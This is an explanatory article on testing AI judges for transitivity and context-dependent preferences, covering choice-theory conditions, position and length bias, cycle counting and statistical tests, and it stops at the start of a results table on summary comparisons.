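# Testing AI judges for transitivity and context-dependent preferences

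## What would it mean for an AI judge's preferences to be coherent?

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use AI judges because essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, and because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

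AI judges' verdicts are mostly used for leaderboards and preference training. Leaderboards combine verdicts over many prompts into win rates (the share of comparisons one model wins against another) and use these to rank the models. In preference training, developers teach a model to write more like the answers the judge picked, often by using a reward model. The reward model learns from the preferred and rejected answers to give any answer a single score, and training then tries to raise the scores of the model's answers. Both uses assume that the verdicts imply one order from worst to best, and that the choice between two answers does not depend on what else the judge is shown. Choice theory, a field shared by economists and psychologists, has exact conditions for both assumptions, and anyone can check them from the verdicts alone, without knowing which answers are really better.

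### Comparing, scoring and ranking

AI judges work in three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and either rates it or accepts or rejects it. In the listwise format, it receives several answers together and picks the best or ranks them all. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), pairwise judging is the format that has recently drawn attention for evaluating models automatically and learning from AI feedback.

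Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they may miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

The formats also differ in the contradictions they permit. Once every answer has one recorded score, a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) cannot occur, because numbers have an order. But scoring can produce ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges assess the same 15,406 answers under five formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, so a program looking for the best answer had to choose among them at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers tied for the top score on 40 to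 47 per cent of prompts. The format also changed which answers were selected. When the researchers used one judge's verdicts to keep a tenth of the prompts, with the best answer to each, the selections from any two formats overlapped by an average of 2 per cent.

A listwise ranking also has no cycles within its own list, but the judge can reverse the order of two answers when they appear in another list. Pairwise verdicts can form cycles, and most of the theory below is about them.

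### Position bias

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first, and the order alone can decide the verdict. A judge that favours an answer because of its place in the prompt has position bias. Zheng and colleagues measured this in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing each judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8 per cent. The test was difficult, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and all three judges are long out of date.

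Newer judges vary widely in position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates one position parameter per judge, with zero meaning no bias and negative values a pull towards the later answer. The estimate was about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judges to choose between news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the summaries reversed the choice in 24 per cent of pairs for the steadiest combination of judge and prompt layout, and in 53 per cent for the least steady. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so the bias was towards the first summary when the article came before the summaries and towards the second when it came after them.

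The order of two options affects a judge's choice most when the judge has little other basis for choosing. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), JEV, a judge that attaches a probability to each choice, compared pairs of statements from political science studies. Where JEV gave its chosen statement a probability below 0.5, swapping the two statements changed the winner in 37 per cent of pairs. Swapping changed the winner in 1.4 per cent of pairs when the probability was between 0.70 and 0.85, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where it was above 0.95. So a change of winner after a swap is often a sign that the judge has no real preference.

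The usual check is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues adopted a cautious rule under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and a split counts as a tie. Verdicts on a numerical scale also allow preference to be separated from the effect of position. Gondara and colleagues used a scale from +2 (the answer in the first slot is much better) to −2. Let *q* be the judge's preference for one particular answer and *b* its bias towards the first slot. The verdict is *b* + *q* when that answer is in the first slot and *b* − *q* when it is in the second, so half the sum of the two verdicts is *b* and half their difference is *q*. On identical inputs, *b* averaged −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89 for a small Nemotron model. The Nemotron model also failed a simpler test, declaring a tie only 42.3 per cent of the time when shown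 an answer next to an exact copy of itself.

Position bias also affects ranked lists. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of producing a ranking and found the most position bias when the judge wrote out the whole list directly, and the least when it worked through pairwise preferences first.

### How strict can transitivity be?

Even with the order held fixed, a judge can pick A on one run and B on the next. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, started from the observation that people, too, do not always choose the same way when facing the same options. Theorists therefore define preference by how often each option is chosen. The choice probability p(A,B) is the probability that the judge picks A when it sees A and B, so p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B). The judge prefers A to B when p(A,B) is above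 one half. Estimating p(A,B) takes repeated judgments. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, for instance, showed their models every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt, several times each.

Suppose p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8. Choice theory has four increasingly strict answers to how often a coherent judge should pick A over C.

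Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if the judge picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. This is ordinary transitivity applied to majority verdicts. If the judge picked A over B and B over C more than half the time, but A over C only 40% of the time, the majority verdicts would form a cycle and no ranking could agree with all three. Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that the standard scoring models all imply this condition, so their results become hard to interpret where it fails.

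Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of the two given probabilities, here 0.7. Some authors use a slightly stricter version, in which p(A,C) must exceed the smaller value unless all three probabilities are equal. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the larger one, here 0.8. The intuition for the strong condition is that if answers sit on a line from worse to better, and B lies between A and C, then the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, and the judge should find it at least as easy to see.

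The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room at all. It gives each answer one score, *s*, and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference of the two scores:

log [ p(A,B) / p(B,A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Differences add along a chain, so log-odds add and odds multiply. The odds of A over B are 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. The odds of B over C are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The odds of A over C must be 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, so p(A,C) = 28/31, or about 0.903.

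| Condition | Required value of p(A,C) | A value that passes but fails the next condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Bradley–Terry model | exactly 0.903 | |

The nesting holds for any numbers. When the judge prefers A to B and B to C, both score differences in the Bradley–Terry model are zero or more. Their sum, the score difference between A and C, is therefore at least as large as either, so the strong condition holds. Strong implies moderate because the larger of two probabilities is never below the smaller. Moderate implies weak because the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C are both at least one half.

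Failing the Bradley–Terry model is much less serious than failing strong stochastic transitivity. The value 0.903 depends on the model's curve for turning score differences into probabilities. L. L. Thurstone's older model uses the normal curve and would put p(A,C) at about 0.914. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) treats both models as special cases of one linear model. A judge with p(A,C) at 0.87 fits neither model but may still have a single scale, while a value of 0.75 rules out a single scale whatever the curve. Si (2026) states in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that, when the data cover every pair, the strong condition holds if and only if each option has one position on a scale and the choice probability depends only on the two positions.

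The moderate and weak conditions also allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others. Si divides the score difference by a difficulty specific to each pair. Under the moderate condition, these difficulties behave like distances, so if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare. Under the weak condition, the difficulties can be anything. For an AI judge, two answers that differ only in one wrong date might be easy to compare, while a short answer in plain prose and a long one full of code might be hard to compare, even if the gap in quality is just as wide.

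Human choices often meet a weaker transitivity condition but fail a stronger one. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent. These choices satisfy the moderate condition but fail the strong one by a wide margin. *JEV versus LLMs* found a similar gap in its judge, which met the weak condition in 98.37 per cent of triples and the strong one in 80.21 per cent. Preferences can therefore produce a nearly consistent order even when their sizes are inconsistent with one another, so a method that relies on those sizes needs more than a consistent order.

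All four conditions concern true probabilities. Estimates from a few runs can violate any of them by chance, so testing them requires statistics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a cruder measure that doesn't need probabilities. It counts the smallest number of the judge's verdicts on a set of answers that would have to change for all the verdicts to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

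### Adding a third answer

Transitivity concerns whether a judge's preferences across separate pairs of answers are consistent with each other. The assumption that the other answers on the page don't affect a preference needs separate conditions, which compare choices from sets of different sizes.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, as R. Duncan Luce defined it in 1959, the odds between two options do not change when a third is added or removed. If the judge picks A over B at odds of 7 to 3 when it sees only those two, it should still pick A seven times for every three times it picks B when C is added. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates Luce's theorem about this condition. If no option in a pair has a zero chance of being picked, the condition holds exactly when every option has one score and the judge picks it from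 any set in proportion to the exponential of that score. With two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, the weights (the exponentials of the scores) of A, B and C are 28, 12 and 3, so a judge shown all three should pick A 65 per cent of the time, B 28 per cent and C 7 per cent.

Regularity is a weaker condition than independence. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one, so C may take its share from A, B or both, in any proportion. Suppose the shares are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and adding C changes them to 0.70 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. Independence fails because the odds of A over B have risen from 7 to 3 to 7 to 2, but regularity holds because A's share has not risen. If the shares were instead 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, regularity would fail too, because adding C would have raised A's share.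 Marketing researchers test for this effect by adding a decoy option and checking whether it shifts the choice between the others, and the same experiment works on an AI judge.

Pairwise data cannot show that independence or regularity holds, because the judge sees only two answers at a time. A judge could match the Bradley–Terry model on every pair and still behave in any way when it sees three answers. At most, pairwise data can rule a condition out. If p(A,C) in the example were 0.6, independence would have to fail. It would require the odds of A over B (7 to 3) multiplied by the odds of B over C (4 to 1) to equal the odds of A over C (3 to 2), and they do not. Regularity could still hold, for instance with shares of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, but testing it requires showing the judge all three answers.

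### Where the conditions come from

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Thurstone brought paired comparisons into psychological measurement in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Luce's axiom followed at the end of the 1950s, and Luce later called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality".

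Tversky (1969) reports the classic experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered Harvard students five gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize, and kept the eight students whose first choices suggested a cycle. One of them chose each gamble over the next one down in prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but chose the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the smallest only 15 per cent of the time. Five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity at the usual level of significance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that such results show intransitive preferences, because a person who switches between several transitive orders can produce the same frequencies, much as Condorcet's voters do.

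### Coherent and wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive, because ranking answers by length can never produce a cycle. It also meets the strong condition, and a third answer never changes its choice between two others. But it is a bad judge, because padding an answer makes it more likely to win. Real judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the summarizing models' first drafts often missed the word count in the prompt. When judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision. The winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 per cent.

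A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has no preference among the answers, but it still passes these tests of transitivity. Averaged over both orders, it picks every answer exactly half the time, so all its choice probabilities are 0.5. These probabilities satisfy the weak, moderate and strong conditions and fit the Bradley–Terry model with equal scores for every answer. A high rate of transitivity therefore means little unless we also know how often the judge can tell the answers apart.

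It is safer to infer error from incoherence than accuracy from coherence. As Zarei and colleagues put it, swapping two summaries cannot change which one is better, so a judge whose verdict changes with the swap is wrong at least once. Likewise, if the answers have a true order, at least one verdict in any cycle is mistaken. Much of the appeal of testing for incoherence is that it provides evidence of error without human labels.

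Coherence is a tempting target when training a judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training schemes that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, as well as for giving correct verdicts. The reward for correctness matters because consistency alone is easy to raise. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent just by adding three worked examples to the prompt, and warned that accuracy might not have improved. Measuring accuracy requires a standard from outside the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Uncorrected AI verdicts on the same pairs could rank the models differently from the human votes.

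## How can a real contradiction be told apart from noise?

Even a judge whose preferences fit a single scale perfectly produces some cycles, because each verdict is a random draw. Suppose an evaluator asks for one verdict on each of three pairs, and the draws are independent. A cycle can run in either direction, so its chance is the sum of two products:

chance of a cycle = p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) + p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C)

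The chance of a cycle is 1/8 + 1/8, or 25 per cent, for a judge that flips coins. The judge in the running example fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.8 and p(A,C) = 0.903. Its chance of a cycle is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.903, or about 10.8 per cent, even though its underlying preferences are transitive.

A judge that meets the moderate condition can produce a cycle on any triple at most 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as the coin-flipper. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, the chance of a cycle rises with p(C,A), which the moderate condition caps at 1 − *m*, where *m* is the smaller of the other two probabilities. At that cap, the chance of a cycle is *m*(1 − *m*), which never exceeds one quarter. Under the weak condition alone, the maximum is 50 per cent, reached by a judge that always picks A over B and B over C but tosses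 a coin between A and C. A true rate above 25 per cent on some triple therefore rules out the moderate condition, and with it the strong condition and the Bradley–Terry model, but the judge may still have a consistent majority order.

A Bradley–Terry judge is equally likely to produce either direction of the cycle, at 5.4 per cent each in the example, because the odds around the loop multiply to one. If one direction is more common, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but the judge may still be transitive. For example, a judge with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 meets the strong condition but produces one cycle more than twice as often as its reverse (11.2 against 4.8 per cent). *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) criticises psychologists who took such an imbalance as support for a theory of intransitive choice.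 The imbalance can occur even when the predicted cycle is very rare, as long as its reverse is rarer.

The order of the answers in each prompt also affects how often cycles appear. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle every time if the evaluator puts A before B, B before C and C before A, but never if A comes before C instead. If the evaluator randomises the order within each pair, this judge produces cycles 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as a judge that flips a coin.

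A raw count of cycles has to be compared with the number that a coherent but noisy judge would produce. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which studied four judges on eight summaries per document, describes its cycles as "not random noise". Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if noise produced a cycle in just 1 per cent of triples, there would be an average of 0.56 cycles per document.

### Kendall's coefficient

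Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the standard way to count cycles in 1940. They called a cycle of three a circular triad. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply their method to AI judges. It needs one verdict on every pair, and it does not require a search through the triples. If *n* is the number of answers and *s* the number of others that a given answer beats, then

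circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all answers

The first term is the number of triples. The second counts the triples in which one answer beats both others, which are exactly the triples without a cycle. If five answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are ten triples and the second term is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so two triples are circular.

The coefficient of consistence is one minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. For *n* answers, that maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when it is even. The maximum for five answers is 5, so the coefficient in the example is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

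A coefficient of 0.6 on five answers is close to chance, since a coin-flipping judge would average 0.5. That judge would average 0.75 on three answers, 0.25 on ten and 0.03 on a hundred. The average falls because the maximum possible number of circular triples shrinks relative to the total number of triples. Pokharel and colleagues show that the coefficient equals one minus the product of the share of circular triples and a factor that rises towards 4 as answers are added. With many answers, no judge can make more than about a quarter of the triples circular, so coin-flipping gives close to the worst possible result. A Bradley–Terry judge with an average cycle rate of 10.8 per cent would score about 0.58 on a hundred answers, even though it has no inconsistent preferences. Coefficients from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for size.

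The same formula works when some comparisons are missing. If the evaluator picks half the pairs at random, about one triple in eight has all three verdicts, which leaves about 20,000 triples for a hundred answers. The share of cycles among those triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

The coefficient describes one run, and a judge can be perfectly consistent within each run but rank the candidates differently in the next. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its rankings from two runs are unrelated. The researchers recommend also measuring agreement between runs with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When they had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek prioritise people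 for homelessness services and emergency care, Llama had the best coefficient of consistence, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run.

Counting cycles can also overstate inconsistency, because one odd verdict can create many cycles. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from high to low, but reverses one pair. If the pair is 0 and 2, there is one cycle. If it is 0 and 101, there are a hundred, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing one verdict would restore a perfect ranking.

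### What repeated judgments show

Repeating a comparison *n* times, instead of asking once, makes it possible to estimate *p*, the probability that the judge picks a given answer. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When *p* is near one half, a margin of 0.05 takes about 385 repeats per pair. Five answers form ten pairs, which require 3,850 judgments, and ten answers form 45 pairs, which require 17,325. A margin of 0.10 takes only 97 repeats per pair.

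Studies of people have to use far fewer repeats. Tversky collected 20 choices per pair, which gives a margin of 0.22 near one half, so an observed frequency of 0.65 would be compatible with no preference. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used 15 choices per pair. People also remember their earlier choices, so experimenters put unrelated questions between the repeats to make the draws roughly independent. An evaluator can call a language model in a fresh context each time, which makes independence much easier to defend. But 385 calls with one prompt estimate the choice probability for that prompt only. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers may shift the probability by more than the margin of error.

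Sampling is unnecessary when a developer exposes a model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labelled two options "1" and "2" and read off the probability of each label as the first token of the reply. This gives the choice probability from one call, without sampling error, but it only works if the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first may reach a different verdict.

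Evaluators often run judges at temperature zero to get repeatable verdicts. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of token is. For a verdict written as a single token, it divides the log-odds between the two labels. A preference of 0.60 at temperature one has odds of 1.5. At a temperature of one half, the odds become 1.5² = 2.25 and the probability rises to 0.69. At one tenth, the probability is 0.98. At zero, the judge always picks the more likely label, so a hundred repeats return the same verdict a hundred times and can't distinguish a preference of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

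A cycle at temperature zero shows that the judge's majority verdicts for those three prompts are intransitive. But the judge could be choosing each winner with a probability of only 0.51, and a trivial change of wording could remove the cycle. Repeating the same call cannot detect this noise, because it comes from the choice of prompt rather than from sampling.

Estimation error is especially troublesome for the strong condition, because testing it means comparing estimates with each other. An evaluator might estimate all three probabilities and count a violation whenever the estimate of p(A,C) is below either of the other two. With 20 repeats per pair, the Bradley–Terry judge in the running example would fail this check about 14 per cent of the time. More repeats would lower that rate, but they would not help a judge whose true probabilities are all 0.8. That judge meets the strong condition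 exactly, yet it would appear to fail about two times in three however many repeats there are, because each of the three estimates is equally likely to be the largest.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between smells, accounted for measurement error when classifying preferences. For each triple of smells, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of values around their measurements, with a spread that matched the measurement error. They classified each set as strongly, moderately or weakly transitive, or as intransitive, and reported how often each label came up. Applied to AI judges, this method would mark borderline cases as uncertain instead of counting them as violations. The alternative is to test formally whether p(A,C) falls below the level transitivity requires by more than sampling error could explain.

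### Testing weak stochastic transitivity

The weak condition is harder to test than it looks because of its geometry, even though it only concerns which side of one half each probability lies on. With three answers, let p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) be the three axes of a cube. Cutting each axis at one half makes eight smaller cubes, one for every combination of majority verdicts. Six of them match the possible rankings, and the other two match the possible cycles. The weak condition is the union of the six ranking cubes, which fills three quarters of the full cube. With five answers, there are ten axes and 1,024 small cubes, only 120 of which match a ranking.

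A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the data fit with a hypothesis imposed and without it. The usual significance threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is correct when the hypothesis has no boundary near the true value. A union of cubes has faces, edges and corners, and a judge with close preferences has true probabilities near them. Suppose the true probability for one pair is exactly one half, and the hypothesis is that it is at least one half. In about half of all samples, the observed frequency satisfies the hypothesis, so the fit is perfect and the test statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. The correct 5 per cent threshold is therefore 2.71, not the 3.84 given in standard tables. When several probabilities are near one half, the reference distribution is a mixture of several chi-squared distributions, with weights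 that depend on the shape of the corner.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne worked this out for the weak condition in 1985 and applied it to Tversky's gambling experiment. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, only one of the violations Tversky had reported was still significant. Few researchers noticed the reanalysis, which had fewer than 25 citations in the next quarter-century, while Tversky's paper had more than 600 in the last 20 years of that period.

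Testing each pair separately does not solve the problem. With ten pairs and a 5 per cent error rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Correcting for this makes each test so strict that it misses real violations.

These older tests take weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, the assumption kept unless there is strong enough evidence against it, so almost any judge passes when the data are sparse. An evaluator who wants to publish a ranking needs positive evidence that the majority verdicts are transitive. Toyoda therefore makes a violation of weak transitivity the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it supports transitivity.

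The test looks at each triple and measures how badly the data fit each of the two possible cycles. Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It requires p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all to be at least one half. For each observed frequency *x* that falls below one half, the test adds a penalty:

2n × [ x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x) ]

where *n* is the number of repeats and the logarithms are natural. For the reverse cycle it adds the same penalty for each frequency above one half. The smaller of the two totals shows how firmly the data exclude a cycle in that triple, and the test statistic is the smallest such value over all triples. If it exceeds 4.23, the evaluator can conclude at the 5 per cent level that the weak condition holds everywhere. The thresholds for the 10 and 1 per cent levels are 2.95 and 7.29.

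Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, the judge picks A over B 70 times, B over C 80 times and A over C 90 times. The penalties against the two possible cycles are 73.6 and 55.0. The statistic is the smaller one, 55.0, which is far above the threshold. If the counts are instead 52, 80 and 55, the majorities still form the ranking A, B, C, but a small change in the last count would produce a cycle. The statistic is therefore only 1.0, too low for the test to certify the ranking. With B still beating C 80 times, A would have to beat C at least 61 times for the ranking to be certified.

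Toyoda checked the test on simulated data with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, running each setting 2,000 times. The hardest case is a judge that splits evenly between A and B and between B and C but always picks C over A. This judge violates the weak condition, but a slight change in either even split can give it a consistent order. The test wrongly certified it as transitive close to 5 per cent of the time, which is the intended error rate. A sequential test that Björn Haddenhorst and colleagues published in 2021 made this mistake much more often, and its error rate rose as comparisons were added. Their method assumes that no true probability is too close to one half, which is not true of this judge. When one pair had a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.6, which creates clear cycles, neither test certified transitivity in any run.

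The number of items affects the new test's chance of recognising a transitive judge, but not its error guarantee. The test assumes independent draws and the same number of comparisons for every pair. At 100 comparisons per pair, ten answers take 4,500 judgments. That is feasible for a handful of answers to one prompt, but a benchmark with thousands of prompts would need millions of judgments.

### The triangle inequality

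Even a true majority cycle can come from mixing consistent rankings, as with Condorcet's voters. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of a dissertation adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Over the term, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. An AI judge could produce a cycle in the same way if the criterion it weighted most, such as accuracy or brevity, changed from run to run.

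Any mixture of strict rankings does obey a limit, however the judge switches between them. No single ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. At most two of the three can hold at once, so their average over any mixture of rankings is at most two:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The triangle inequality tests whether a judge's choices could come from switching between consistent rankings. If they do, the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 2, and the same limit applies to the reverse cycle. A cycle with every probability at 0.65 adds up to 1.95 and passes, while one with every probability at 0.7 adds up to 2.1 and fails. Under this test, a judge that picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C just as often, must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A judge that picks A over C only 70 per cent of the time cannot be switching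 between rankings, although it meets the weak condition, which requires only that it pick A over C at least half the time.

| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(C,A) | Chance of a cycle in one draw of three verdicts | Weak condition | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | met | met |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.097 | 10.8% | met | met |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 31.8% | violated | met |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 37% | violated | violated |
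| 1, 1, 0.5 | 50% | met | violated |

Passing is weak evidence that the judge switches between rankings. A judge with a fixed cyclical preference that gave the wrong verdict 35 per cent of the time would produce the same 0.65 on every pair. The result also depends on temperature, since halving it turns 0.65 into 0.78 and makes the same cycle fail. For single-token verdicts, temperature doesn't affect whether a judge meets the weak, moderate and strong conditions, because it never changes which of two probabilities is larger or which side of one half each is on.

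For up to five items, choice probabilities fit a mixture of strict rankings if and only if they satisfy the triangle inequalities. With five items, only about 5 per cent of all possible combinations of probabilities satisfy all of these inequalities, while 12 per cent satisfy the weak condition. Further inequalities apply to larger sets, and Regenwetter and colleagues give the total as 910 for six items and 87,472 for seven.

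*Transitivity of preferences* also reports a repeat of Tversky's experiment, without his selection of people who seemed prone to cycles. Eighteen students each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five, giving 54 data sets. Only two data sets violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student, and a 5 per cent test would produce two or three violations by chance. In simulations the test caught 76.6 per cent of violations on average, so low power probably doesn't explain why it found so few. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the weak condition on the same data, three data sets violated it but still fit a mixture of rankings, the same pattern as the adviser's, though chance could again account for all three.

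Counting cycles would not have singled out the two sets that failed the test. They contained 29 and 46 cycles, while the sets that passed contained from 0 to 55. In a commentary on the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object for similar reasons to its numerical index of intransitivity, and reclassify its participants using the weak condition and the mixture model.

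### Do language models rank seven moral principles?

Wasson and colleagues applied these ideas to language models' moral choices. Each question described two situations in a sentence each, such as a student copying a classmate's answers and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and the model had to pick the morally worse one. Each situation involved a violation of one of seven principles: fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty, sanctity, care for physical well-being or care for feelings. The researchers divided the situations into six groups, from most to least severe. For each group, they wrote a question for each of the 21 possible pairs of principles and presented the two situations in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning.

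The study used two thresholds to test whether a model's choices followed a single order. To meet the looser one, there must be a ranking of the seven principles for which the model picks the higher-ranked principle in every pair with a probability of at least 0.5. This is essentially the weak condition, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The stricter threshold raises the minimum probability to 0.9, and only 8 sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 met the looser threshold in 9 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in none, so its choices usually leaned toward a single order but never followed it consistently on every pair.

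Sixty per cent is far higher than chance would produce. Of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choices over 21 pairs, only 5,040 (0.24 per cent) match a ranking, so sixty sets of coin flips would probably not contain even one that does.

The third standard was a mixture of rankings. The triangle inequalities are not sufficient for seven items, so the researchers used a program to search for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the model's probabilities. It found such weights for 13 of the 60 sets. Switching between several rankings therefore describes these models less well than following one order loosely.

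Because the researchers read the probabilities directly, sampling error cannot explain the failures, but the layout of the prompt may explain many of them. Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the set of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. In one group, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. The 60 tests treat the two orders separately, whereas evaluators of AI judges usually average them to cancel position bias.

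An AI judge's verdicts can look more or less coherent when pooled over many prompts than they do on any one prompt. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the looser threshold and the mixture standard, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Yet none of Gemini's 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture. The average of several mixtures is always another mixture, so averaging can create a fit to the mixture model but never destroy one. Averaging can also make verdicts meet the weak condition, but it can make them fail it too. Suppose p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 on one prompt, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 on another. Each prompt has a consistent order, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

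## How often do AI judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

Published cycle rates for AI judges range from zero to about 15 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers define a contradiction, how many calls they make to the judge and how similar the compared answers are. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025 except JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026.

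### Eight summaries of the same article

The most detailed study is *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, from April 2026. It uses SummEval, a public dataset of machine-written summaries that people have rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers took 30 articles with eight summaries each and had four AI judges compare every pair of summaries on each criterion, with no ties allowed. Each judge made every comparison three times, for a total of 40,320 calls. The study doesn't describe swapping the order of the summaries, and three calls can't be split evenly between two orders, so position bias may have caused some of the cycles.

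The table gives the share of triples that formed a cycle and, in brackets, the share of articles with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
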